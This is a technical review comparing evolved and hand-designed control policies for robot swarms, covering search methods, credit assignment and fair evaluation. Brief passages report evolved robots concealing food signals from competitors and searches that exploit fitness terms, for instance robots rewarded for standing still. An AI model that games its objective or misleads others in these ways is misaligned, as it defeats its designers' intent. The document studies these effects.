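# Evolved and hand-designed policies for groups of agents: when evolved group behaviour can be relied on

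## What is a decentralised group policy, and what does it mean to rely on one?

A decentralised group policy is a rule that each agent in a group follows using what it senses nearby, without a central controller. Most of the research on such policies comes from swarm robotics, which tries to get useful work out of many simple robots. In *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, Kuckling (2023) mentions space exploration, search in disaster areas and farming as proposed uses, and notes that no swarm was yet doing such work outside research.

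Rajbhandari and Sofge (2023), in *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, simulated twenty miniature blimps in a square arena. The blimps start at random positions near the centre and have sixty seconds to spread out, as they might at the start of a search for survivors. No blimp has a view of the whole arena. Each one senses how close its nearest neighbour is in each of eight directions, and it can also sense the walls. These readings are its local observation. Its policy is the rule that turns the readings, and any memory the blimp keeps, into a movement. All twenty blimps run copies of one policy, so they are a homogeneous group.

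A fitness function is a formula that scores a policy so that it can be compared with others. Rajbhandari and Sofge divided the arena into 16 squares and computed the entropy of the group's distribution over them, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the blimps in square $i$. If all twenty blimps are in one square, the entropy is 0. If five are in each of the four central squares, it is about 1.39. The maximum is about 2.72, with one blimp in each of twelve squares and two in each of the other four. A blimp cannot compute this entropy from its own readings, because it cannot count how many others are in each square.

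### From the group's goal to one robot's rule

The design problem is that people describe what they want the group to do, such as "spread out evenly", but, as Kuckling points out, they can't program a swarm directly. They have to write a program for the individual robot and predict what will happen when many robots running it interact.

It is sometimes easy to work out what a group will do from the rule its members follow. For example, three robots follow the rule "move away from your nearest neighbour" in a corridor 12 metres long, starting 5, 6 and 8 metres from the left end. Each robot treats a wall as a neighbour standing as far behind the wall as the robot is in front of it. The robot at 5 metres has its nearest neighbour on its right, so it moves left. The robots at 6 and 8 metres have theirs on the left, so they move right. After moving half a metre each, they are at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5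 metres. The middle robot now has equal gaps on both sides and stays still while the outer two keep moving away. After some further adjustment, they settle at 2, 6 and 10 metres, the most even spacing the corridor allows, although the rule includes neither the corridor's length nor the number of robots.

Cortés and Bullo, in *Coordination and geometric optimization via distributed dynamical systems*, analysed this rule for any number of points moving in a convex polygon. They tracked the smallest clearance in the group, which is either half the distance between the two closest points or the shortest distance from a point to the wall, whichever is smaller. (In the corridor it rises from half a metre to two metres.) They proved that the rule never lowers this clearance, and that the points tend towards layouts in which each point with the smallest clearance sits at the centre of its own territory.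 So a local rule can raise a group-wide measure. But the proof does not guarantee the best possible layout, and it assumes ideal points with perfect sensing and no inertia. Rajbhandari and Sofge wrote a similar rule for their robots, and the blimps spread out. On the Anki Vector, a small wheeled robot, the rule seemed to favour the edges of the arena.

Working backwards from the result to the rule is much harder, partly because different rules can produce similar results, so somebody who saw only the final positions could not tell which rule had produced them. Cortés and Bullo also studied a different rule for the same clearance measure, "move towards the centre of your own territory". In their simulations with 16 points, the two rules reached clearances of about 0.26 and 0.25 metres. In the arena task, the evolved blimps move away from close neighbours, while the evolved wheeled robots spin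 in circles and reverse whenever the proximity sensor detects a robot in front. Both groups end up well spread.

The other reason is that a swarm's behaviour depends on encounters that nobody can list in advance. *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) concludes that nobody can work out what each robot has to do to produce a desired group behaviour, except for particular classes of task under restrictive assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2016) is more cautious, stating that it remains unclear when and how local rules can encode a global objective. Its method starts from recordings of a group that already behaves as desired and infers a local reward that would explain the behaviour. This worked on two well-known model systems, but the designer of a new swarm usually has no such group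 to record.

### The formal problem

The standard mathematical model for tasks of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions.) Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from the following parts, here matched to the blimps:

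- a set of agents, the twenty blimps;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, such as the position and speed of every blimp;
- a set of actions for each agent, here the velocities a blimp can command;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
- a set of local observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation, here the distance readings;
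- a single reward that the whole team shares and that depends on the state and on everyone's actions;
- a horizon (the number of steps before the task ends) or a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

A local policy maps one agent's history of observations and actions to its next action. A joint policy $\pi$ is the collection of local policies, one per agent, and its value is the total reward it can expect to collect:

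$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ the actions of all the agents at that step, and $H$ the horizon. The blimp task fits this model if the reward is zero until the last step and then equals the entropy. The swarm version, which Šošić and colleagues call a swarMDP, also requires the agents to be interchangeable and share one policy.

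The difficulty comes from combining a shared reward with private information. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on coordination between learning agents, explains that the reward depends on the joint action, but each agent must choose using only its own history. Amato gives a formula for the number of possible policies. With two possible observations, two actions and three steps, an agent can face seven different histories (one at the first step, two at the second, four at the third), so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Two agents have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ joint policies. Requiring both to run the same policy reduces this to 128, which is one attraction of homogeneous groups. Lengthening the task increases the number of policies far more than adding agents does. At ten steps, a single agent already has $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits.

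Even methods cleverer than listing every policy have limits. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. This means that no algorithm can solve every case exactly in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably need doubly exponential time. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle in which the environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing what the other has seen, and the team pays a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to one legal tiling. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, the agents must have a complete legal tiling built into their policies before they start. A single controller that saw both positions would only have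 to choose two tiles that fit.

This is a worst-case result, so particular tasks can still be easy. For example, a one-line rule spreads blimps over an arena quite well. But the result helps explain why swarm designers rarely claim to have found the best policy. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) cite the theorem in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* when they say that finding an optimal solution in reasonable time is currently infeasible. They also describe a field that relies on experiments where it lacks theory, so trust in a swarm policy has to come mostly from tests.

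### Writing a policy or searching for one

The most common way to get a policy is to write it by hand. A person guesses a rule, runs it in a simulator, watches what the group does and adjusts the rule until the result looks good enough. The outcome is called a designed policy. Kuckling judges that this method often gives reasonably good results but is slow, prone to error and heavily dependent on the designer's skill. The adjustments may also never produce a satisfactory policy.

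The alternative is to have a computer search for a policy. The designer supplies a fitness function and a space of possible policies, usually neural networks that take in sensor readings and output motor commands. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the ones whose groups score best. The best policy it finds is called an evolved policy. According to the review *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, most of the notable work of this type gives every robot an identical copy of the policy and scores the swarm as a whole. This avoids having to work out how much each robot contributed. The search normally finishes before the robots go to work, but in a variant called embodied evolution, the robots exchange and vary policies among themselves while they operate.

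Modular design mixes the two routes. People write a set of behaviours and conditions for switching between them, and the computer searches over ways of combining them. Kuckling's example is AutoMoDe-Vanilla, which assembles its policies from twelve hand-written modules. The modules bring in human knowledge, but they also limit the search to policies that can be built from them, which may not include one that does what a new task needs.

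A designer who uses search still has to exercise judgement, but in writing a formula that scores the group's behaviour rather than a rule for the robot. A computer then finds a rule that scores highly. When the search ends, it is still unclear whether that rule can be trusted.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling a group policy reliable can mean at least four things: it scores well in the conditions it was built in, it scores well where people will use it, it keeps scoring well when conditions change, or it does what its designers intended. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the next.

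The easiest thing to show is that a policy scores well in its training conditions, meaning the simulator, group size, starting positions and noise used to evolve or tune it. Rajbhandari and Sofge ran their best evolved network and their hand-written rule sixty times each and reported the average and spread of the scores. Sixty runs give a fair idea of how each policy would score on another run in the same simulator. A small caveat is that the simulator's accuracy seemed to depend on the computer's speed, and running several simulations in parallel may have slowed the robots' responses.

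Performance in the conditions of use has to be measured separately, on real robots, because physical robots differ from simulated ones. This difference is known as the reality gap. A policy can score lower on real robots than in simulation, and two policies that tied in simulation can drop by different amounts. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* found that many studies stopped at simulation, and that when researchers did run robot experiments, they were often isolated demonstrations. The blimp study was done only in simulation, with physical tests left for future work.

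Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from the training conditions in a stated way. The difference has to be stated because a group that copes with the loss of five blimps may still fail in a draught. Swarms have a general reputation for robustness. Kuckling's explanation is that no robot has a role that only it can fill and each responds only to its immediate neighbours, so adding or removing a few should do little harm. This is a good argument about swarms in general, but it doesn't establish that any particular policy is robust. For example, a network evolved with twenty blimps in the arena may never have received the crowded sensor readings that forty would produce.

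The claim that a group does what was intended differs from the other three claims, which all take the score for granted. Intended behaviour is what the people who set the task want from the group, including whatever the fitness function leaves out. The entropy formula counts blimps per square but has no term for collisions or for finding anybody. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), a policy guided by laser range-finding covered a simulated corridor quickly by strongly favouring forward motion, with a slightly higher risk of collision. Whether the speed is worth the added risk depends on what the robots are for, and can't be judged from a coverage figure alone.

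Birattari and colleagues describe a common routine in which the designer runs the search, looks at the resulting behaviour, adds or removes terms in the objective function and runs the search again. The designer is judging the behaviour by a standard that the objective function missed. A behaviour can also score worse on the objective function and still be what people want. If four blimps left their squares to gather over a survivor, the entropy would fall, though a rescue team would surely want them to do it. Another sixty runs in the simulator would give a more precise average for the entropy, but would not show whether entropy was the right thing to measure.

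## How does evolutionary search turn a group score into a rule for each agent?

Evolutionary search improves a policy using only the group's scores, so nobody has to work out why one policy did better than another. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, describe a complete method of this kind, EvoStick, with a fixed value for every setting. They call its set-up typical of the field and use it as a baseline for their own modular method, which performed better on real robots.

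### EvoStick step by step

EvoStick produces policies for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. Each policy is a neural network with 24 inputs: eight proximity readings, eight light readings, three readings of the floor's shade, and five values computed from the signals of other robots within 0.7 metres. The inputs connect directly to two outputs, which set the speeds of the left and right wheels ten times a second. Each speed therefore depends on a weighted sum of the 24 inputs. The network has 50 parameters, each between −5 and 5, made up of 48 weights and presumably one constant for each wheel. It has no memory, so the same inputs always produce the same speeds.

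The search for those 50 numbers goes like this:

1. Generate 100 networks at random.
2. Put a copy of one network in every robot, run the simulated swarm ten times and record the scores. Do the same for the other 99.
3. Keep the 20 networks with the best scores, unchanged.
4. Make 80 new networks by copying members of the best 20 and adding a random number to each of the 50 parameters. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
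5. Go back to step 2 with the new set of 100.
6. After a fixed number of generations, run the final 100 again and choose the network with the highest mean score.

Ten runs are a small sample, so a mediocre network can get into the best 20 by luck. The fresh runs at the end reduce the chance that the final choice is due to luck.

Francesca and colleagues allowed 200,000 simulated runs per task. From this it is easy to derive the length of the search:

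$$100 \text{ networks} \times 10 \text{ runs} = 1{,}000 \text{ runs per generation}, \qquad \frac{200{,}000}{1{,}000} = 200 \text{ generations}$$

Over 200 generations, EvoStick tries $100 + 199 \times 80 = 16{,}020$ different networks, or slightly fewer if the final runs come out of the same budget. Each run lasts 120 simulated seconds, and the whole search covers about 278 days of simulated time. On a 400-core cluster, the search took around two hours and twenty minutes. The people who designed policies by hand for the same tasks had four hours per task.

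In one of these tasks, twenty robots have to gather in a white shelter that is open on one side. The fitness function adds up the number of robots in the shelter, $N(t)$, over the whole run:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} N(t)$$

Ten robots that each stay for one minute earn the same score as five that each stay for two. The search keeps only this score from the simulation, so it treats the two cases the same.

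Suppose a mutation gives the floor sensors weights that cancel the forward drive on white ground. Robots with this network slow down when they enter the shelter, so $N(t)$ stays higher and the network has a better chance of being among the best 20. Among its mutated copies, those that stop more reliably on white tend to survive. After enough generations, every robot in the swarm may in effect follow the rule "stop on white", although nobody wrote that rule and the search does not record which weights produce it.

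### Other ways to choose the next candidates

EvoStick uses a crude mutation that changes all 50 parameters at once, by about 0.8 each on average, regardless of which earlier changes helped. A useful change to one weight may therefore come with harmful changes to several others.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adjusts its mutations as it goes. Instead of a list of surviving networks, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights and draws each new candidate $w$ from it:

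$$w = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here $m$ is the current best guess at the weights, $\sigma$ is the overall step size and $C$ is a covariance matrix, which describes which weights tend to change together. After each generation, CMA-ES moves $m$ towards the candidates that scored best and reshapes $C$ to make similar steps more likely. For example, if a stronger weight on the left wheel helps only when the matching weight on the right wheel also grows, later candidates become more likely to raise both. CMA-ES also increases $\sigma$ when successive steps point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. Using $C$ means storing and updating more numbers, since it has 1,275 separate entries for 50 weights.

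xNES, the exponential natural evolution strategy, uses the same kind of distribution but derives its updates from a gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the distribution's parameters and $f(w)$ for the fitness of a group that runs the weights $w$, then

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[f(w)] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w \mid \theta)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over candidates, so xNES can estimate it from the scores alone, without a formula for how the weights affect the group. In practice, it replaces the raw scores with values that depend on the candidates' ranking. The method is called "natural" because it then rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the distribution changes, rather than how much the numbers in $\theta$ change. "Exponential" refers to a matrix exponential in the update, which keeps the covariance matrix valid.

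EvoStick, CMA-ES and xNES leave the wiring of the network as the designer set it. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Rajbhandari and Sofge used for their blimps, evolves the wiring as well as the weights. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, explain that NEAT begins with small networks and adds structure over the generations. Each new piece gets a unique historical marking, so NEAT can line up the pieces that two parent networks share when it combines them. Because new structure often needs time before its weights work well, NEAT sorts networks into species by their shared markings and reduces competition between species. The additions can be small. In a gathering task that Gomes and colleagues studied, the networks started with 71 neurons and links in total, and the simplest ones to score above 0.85 had about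 82 or 83.

### Which agent gets the credit?

All these methods need a score for each candidate, but the fitness function scores a group. In a homogeneous group, every agent runs the same policy, so the group's score is also the policy's score. This removes the need for credit assignment, or working out each agent's contribution. The agents can still behave differently, because those in different places receive different sensor readings.

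If the agents run different policies, the designer has to decide whether to select individuals or whole teams. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested selection by individual score and by team score, each with teams of clones and with mixed teams. They simulated teams of ten small robots in an arena 50 centimetres square. Each robot had a neural network with 32 weights, which was identical across a cloned team and different for every robot in a mixed team. The robots had to push tokens to a target zone along one wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large one needed at least two.

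They ran each combination 20 times on each of three tasks, with 100 teams and 300 generations per run. Then they tested the best team from every run another 1,000 times.

| Task | Tokens | Points for each token | Highest team scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers it | Mixed teams, selection of individuals |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | 1 to every member of the team | Cloned teams, either kind of selection |
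| Altruistic foraging | 6 small and 4 large | Small: 1 to the robot that delivers it. Large: 1 to every member | Cloned teams, either kind of selection |

Mixed teams outperformed cloned teams at individual foraging because a mixed population contains 1,000 different networks per generation, while a cloned one contains only 100. When Waibel and colleagues made the numbers equal, the advantage disappeared.

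In cooperative foraging, the best scores of cloned teams were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. Cloned teams still scored higher when Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of networks and gave points only to the robots that moved the token, so unclear credit can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that coordination is harder to evolve in a mixed team because each robot has to work with nine different partners, who change every generation.

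In the altruistic task, a robot could lower its own score by helping its team. A large token was worth ten points to the team and a small one was worth one. Each robot received one point for a large token whether or not it helped to push it, and helping took time that it could have spent on small tokens. Selection on individuals in mixed teams favoured behaviour that reduced the team's score. The robots collected most of the small tokens but very few of the large ones. They collected a larger share of the large tokens under every other combination of team composition and level of selection.

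Selecting whole mixed teams changed what the robots collected, but it did not significantly raise the team's score. Good networks can end up in bad teams, and vice versa, so team scores are a poor guide to which networks to keep. With cloned teams, Waibel and colleagues found no significant difference between selecting individuals and selecting teams. They picked parents with a probability proportional to score, so the chance that a parent comes from a team of ten clones with scores $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ is the sum of those scores divided by the population's total, whether selection is by individual or by team. They also found no difference when they kept the best 30%, a rule closer to EvoStick's. This is fairly strong support for cloned groups, but only for tasks without specialised roles, since they left out tasks that reward specialisation.

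Competition between individuals can also change what robots reveal to each other. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved robots that competed for food. According to Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, ten robots shared a small arena, and each could emit a blue light that the others detected with their cameras. Mitri and colleagues report that within a few generations the robots were finding the food while flashing at random. But because robots gathered at the food, their lights revealed its position to competitors, and selection soon favoured robots that concealed it.

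Discover Magazine reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food and around 10% did so most of the time. About a third of the robots were strongly attracted to light, and another third moved away from it. Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment never became complete because the light carried less information as fewer robots lit up near food, so hiding it brought less benefit. Selection against the light weakened until new mutations balanced it.

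The search had worked correctly, because concealment raised the score of the robot that practised it. In a cloned group with a single group score, a policy that kept robots away from food would lower its own score. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the general claim that performance on the user's objective improves as each individual's interest comes closer to the group's welfare. The problem is most likely to return in embodied evolution, where robots exchange policies while they work, because groups evolved in this way are usually mixed rather than cloned, as Waibel and colleagues note.

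### Why a search can stall, and what novelty search changes

Selection needs differences in score that point towards better policies. If a task is so hard that all the random policies fail equally badly, there are no such differences. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. A fitness function can also be deceptive, meaning that the intermediate steps towards a good policy score worse than the steps towards a poor one.

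Gomes and colleagues studied both problems in a simulated task with five robots and a battery charger that holds one robot at a time. The fitness function was

$$F = 0.9 \times \frac{\text{robots alive at the end}}{5} + 0.1 \times \text{average energy as a share of the maximum}$$

Each robot starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses 5 units a second when it stands still and 10 at full speed. The run lasts 250 seconds, but without charging, even a motionless robot runs out after 200. Gomes and colleagues found that only about 1% of random networks kept any robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so they added the energy term to give the search differences in score to select on.

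The term also rewarded robots for standing still. Robots that never charge run out of power after 100 seconds at full speed, giving the group a score of 0.02, but last 200 seconds if they stand still, giving it 0.04. The search can therefore double the score by making the robots stop, but robots that don't move are unlikely to find the charger. The search could also get stuck on a policy in which one robot occupied the charger until the end while the other four died. The survivor adds 0.18 to the score, and the group can't do much better unless that robot learns to leave the charger and the others learn to use it. Of 30 searches guided by fitness, ten came close to the maximum score and ten never produced a policy that reliably kept even one robot alive.

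Novelty search replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The designer first chooses a few numbers to describe what the group did. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance, in those numbers, from the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, in the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

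Gomes and colleagues set $k$ to 15. Once the search has produced many groups that stand still, another such group scores almost nothing, so selection favours other behaviours. The search never uses fitness to choose parents, but the experimenter still needs it to pick the best policy found.

For the charging task, Gomes and colleagues first described a group's behaviour by the number of surviving robots and their average energy. Novelty search then consistently found policies that kept four or five robots alive, and it scored significantly higher than the fitness-guided search. When they added the robots' speed and distance from the charger to the description, the scores fell, because groups could now behave in many new ways without keeping their members alive, and the search mostly explored these.

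Novelty search succeeded with a two-number description of behaviour that was almost a restatement of the fitness function, but a less carefully chosen description misdirected the search. Adding fitness back into selection fixed this. In one version, a candidate received its novelty score only if its fitness passed a threshold, which rose with the population's median fitness. In another, the selection score was three parts novelty to one part fitness. Both versions reached high scores with either description. The designer still has to decide what matters when using novelty search.

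In a second task, seven robots had to gather in one place in an arena three metres square, but they could detect each other only within 25 centimetres. Fitness depended on the robots' average distance from the centre of the group at the end. Fitness-guided search did well, and its final scores did not differ significantly from those of novelty search with the most complete behaviour description. Novelty search was ahead between about the fifth and fortieth generations, while fitness-guided search was still producing robots that wandered about or did not move.

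The two searches also found different rules. Fitness-guided search usually produced robots that drove in large circles and stopped when they met. Novelty search often produced robots that went to the walls and used them to find each other. A policy that only sends robots to the walls spreads them out and scores badly, so fitness-guided search tends to discard it before the robots can evolve to use the walls to meet. A reader can therefore learn little from a good final score about which rule the search found or which ones it never tried.

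### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning also improves a policy by trial and error, but it can use feedback from within an episode. An EvoStick run lasts 1,200 control steps. With twenty robots, that makes 24,000 settings of a robot's wheels, and the search reduces them all to one score. A common form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, instead adjusts the chance of each action according to the rewards that follow it. For a single agent with policy parameters $\phi$, the rule is

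$$\nabla_\phi V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} G_t\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history at step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $G_t$ the total reward from that step onwards. The formula resembles the one for xNES. The difference is in what varies: xNES draws a set of weights once, uses it for the whole run and gives it credit for the whole score, whereas a policy gradient varies the actions at each step and gives an action no credit for rewards that came before it.

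How much this helps depends on the task. In the shelter task, the number of robots inside can serve as a reward at every step. Francesca and colleagues also used a task in which the robots must form a connected network over the largest possible area, and its score depends only on their final positions. With no reward before the last step, $G_t$ is the same for every action in a run, and most of the advantage is lost. The designer can add rewards for intermediate steps, but must know which steps are useful.

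Step-by-step rewards don't identify which agents contributed to the result either. If a thirteenth robot enters the shelter, the shared reward rises for all twenty, including those driving in the wrong direction. Many methods address this by using information about all the agents during training, even though each agent will later act on its own readings.

Evolution needs a score for the whole run and a simulator fast enough to do a very large number of runs. Policy gradients need informative rewards during the run and a policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. Evolution doesn't need this smoothness, so it can also search over policies made of switches, rules or program code.

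### Language models that rewrite programs

Code is hard to evolve by random mutation because most random changes to a program stop it from running. A language model can propose changes that usually leave the program able to run, and it can base them on a record of what went wrong. Some researchers use a similar process to improve the written instructions of language-model agents, but two recent systems evolve program code for settings with several agents.

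*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a simulated sumo match between two round robots, in which a robot loses if it touches the edge of the ring. The search starts with a pool of one policy that acts at random. A language model writes a program from a description of the game, and the program plays against the pool. The model then reads the program and a log of its matches, lists the faults and suggests changes. In one example, the model listed too much reliance on fixed thrusts and angles as a fault in the first program, and the rewritten version raised the win rate against the pool from 47% to 55%. A program joins the pool once its win rate passes 60%, and later rounds begin from the three programs with the highest ratings. Selection works much as it does in EvoStick, but the changes are based on the model's diagnosis instead of random noise.

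After 20 rounds, the resulting policy had a win rate of 1.00 against each of four comparison policies, but these were weak opponents. One acted at random, and a language model had written the other three from simpler prompts. The simplest of those three had a win rate of only 0.54 against the random policy. No expert had written any of the four, so the result doesn't show how PolicyEvolve compares with a designed policy. The game is also a two-player contest, and Lv and colleagues leave cooperative tasks to future work.

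In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) compared their program with much stronger competing methods. The task was to move many robots through a shared space without collisions while new jobs kept arriving. People set the goals and constraints, and coding agents (language models that can edit and run software) repeatedly changed the program, tested it in simulation and looked for the cause of delays. The agents revised a single codebase, with guidance from people, rather than a population of candidates. The resulting program is a central planner that directs all the robots, not a local policy that each robot runs for itself. The approach is therefore related to evolutionary search but differs from the method that produced the blimps' policy.

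One test used five problems from the 2024 League of Robot Runners, a programming competition. Eder and colleagues gave the coding agent existing planning algorithms, including the method that won in 2023. On the most crowded map, which had 800 robots, an early version completed only 54 jobs. This rose to about 2,400 once waiting robots turned in advance towards their next move, and passed 4,000 once the planner compared possible moves in short simulations. The final program averaged 4,253 jobs, 35% more than the 3,150 completed by the better of the top two entries from 2024. On the four less crowded problems, the gain was between 7% and 11%. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700. It started from good algorithms written by people, so these figures measure an improvement on human work rather than the performance of a policy found from scratch.

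The other test used detailed simulations of warehouses that run on technology from KNAPP, a company that employs some of the paper's authors. The agent started from a specification that required the program to guarantee, under stated assumptions, that it would finish every accepted job in a limited time unless someone withdrew or replaced the job. The first version applied the guarantee so strictly that the robots moved almost one by one and completed hardly any orders. After about 178 hours of development, which cost around $4,800, the program completed 775 orders an hour on the main map, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own system. The gains on five further maps were mostly larger, but they are much weaker evidence because KNAPP had not tuned its system for those maps.

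Eder and colleagues also prove that the warehouse program avoids collisions and keeps its guarantee if the assumptions hold. Such a proof is an advantage over a network supported only by its scores. They present readable code as another advantage, but acknowledge that the agent's successive fixes produced large, tangled programs that developers find hard to check or change.

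## Which does better on the task it was built for, the evolved or the designed policy?

Neither kind of policy always wins. In simulation, evolved policies have beaten designed ones at getting blimps over a wall, finding targets and clearing debris. They have lost at surrounding a target and at foraging in small groups. Researchers can easily give one side an advantage accidentally, so how much a win means depends on how they set up the comparison.

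### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ideally, the two policies differ only in whether they were evolved or designed by hand. Sensors are the most obvious thing to match. *Novelty and Objective-based Neuroevolution of a Physical Robot Swarm* (Stonedahl, Stonedahl and colleagues, 2017) compared evolved and hand-written policies for eight LEGO robots that had to find targets in a walled course. Both kinds of policy received the same 12 distance readings and returned a turning angle. If the hand-written program had received only the reading straight ahead, a win for the evolved networks might have shown only that extra sensors help.

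Giving the evolved and designed policies the same information and abilities is harder when the designed policy comes from earlier work. Ericksen, Moses and Forrest (2017), in *Automatically Evolving a General Controller for Robot Swarms*, evolved networks for foraging robots and compared them with two published algorithms. Robots running those algorithms had the nest's location, could detect whether they were carrying anything and could store information for later. Ericksen and colleagues therefore gave the networks a light above the nest to steer by, an input indicating whether the robot was carrying anything, a compass, and the ability to mark the ground as ants do with pheromone. The match is still approximate because one of the algorithms stores each robot's place on a planned route.

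Both policies also need to run in the same simulator and be scored with the same formula, but even a shared formula can favour the evolved policy. Evolution uses the formula as its fitness function, while a person often works from a description such as "spread out evenly", and the two can differ. One remedy is to give the designer the formula and the simulator and let them adjust their policy until its score stops rising.

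Effort is the hardest thing to equalise. *Spiking Neural Networks as a Controller for Emergent Swarm Agents* (2024) compares two kinds of evolved policy and allows both the same population size and number of iterations. A person's effort can't be matched to a search's in this way, because a person tries far fewer rules but learns more from each. Francesca and colleagues at least fixed the time, giving the human experts in their controlled study four hours per task. Rajbhandari and Sofge do not report how long they spent on their designed policies, so a reader can't tell whether more time would have produced better ones.

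### Why the winner needs fresh runs

The highest score in a search usually overstates how good the winning candidate is. Each score depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest tends to select a lucky candidate.

Take 100 candidates that are all equally good. Call their true average score $\mu$ and the standard deviation of a single run $\sigma$. The search averages each candidate over 10 runs, so the averages vary around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32\sigma$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the apparent best is therefore

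$$\mu + 2.51 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}} \approx \mu + 0.8\sigma$$

The candidate that scored best looks 0.8 standard deviations better than the others but is no better. If the researchers run it another ten times, its expected average is $\mu$, because they didn't choose it for its luck in those runs.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine and the exaggeration is smaller, but it can still matter. The evolved blimps' entropy had a standard deviation of 0.10 per run, so the exaggeration in this example would be 0.08, nearly as large as the designed policy's lead of 0.09 in that task.

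The EvoStick method runs its final 100 networks again before picking one. This improves the choice, but the winner's average in those runs is again the highest of 100, so an unbiased estimate of its performance needs another set of runs. People who design by hand introduce the same bias when they choose between versions of a rule. Someone who tries ten equally good versions, with ten runs each, and keeps the one that scores best will overrate it by about half a standard deviation of the run scores, on average. Researchers should therefore report scores for both kinds of policy from runs that weren't used to choose them.

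The effect is probably visible in Rajbhandari and Sofge's wall-climbing task, which is scored by the number of blimps that get over a wall. Their search ran each network only once, so luck had a lot of influence on the scores. After the first few generations, the best network of each generation got about 18 blimps over, but the final winner averaged 16.7 in sixty more runs. They used the retested average in their comparison, so their results don't have this bias. But the search may have passed over a better network for a luckier one, which would put the evolved policy at a disadvantage.

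*On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a study of robots that forage in pairs, goes further by retesting the best policy from every independent evolutionary run, with ten random trials per configuration. This corrects for luck and shows how much the result depends on which run produced the policy.

### Five contests between evolved and designed robots

Rajbhandari and Sofge compared evolved and designed policies on three tasks, using simulated blimps and, for one task, simulated wheeled robots. They ran NEAT for 50 generations, mostly with default settings from a test problem about landing a simulated spacecraft. Then they ran the best network from the last generation and the designed policy 60 times each. Every run lasted 60 seconds. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Higher scores are better in every row.

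| Task | Evolved | Designed | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 20 blimps | 2.53 (0.10) | 2.62 (0.12) | −0.8 |
| Coverage, 10 wheeled robots | 2.09 (0.083) | 1.87 (0.20) | +1.4 |
| Wall climbing, blimps that sense distance | 16.70 (1.12) | 12.13 (3.78) | +1.6 |
| Wall climbing, blimps that count neighbours | 16.72 (1.32) | 15.33 (1.58) | +1.0 |
| Surrounding a target, 6 blimps | −2.21 (0.70) | −1.24 (0.14) | −1.9 |

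The last column, calculated from the other figures, makes tasks with different units comparable. It is the evolved mean minus the designed mean, divided by a combined standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{m_E - m_D}{\sqrt{(s_E^2 + s_D^2)/2}}$$

A positive value favours the evolved policy. The smallest difference is in blimp coverage, where an evolved group would still beat a designed group in about 28% of paired runs if the scores are roughly normal. But with 60 runs of each policy, even this difference is more than four standard errors, so luck in the test runs is unlikely to explain any of the five results.

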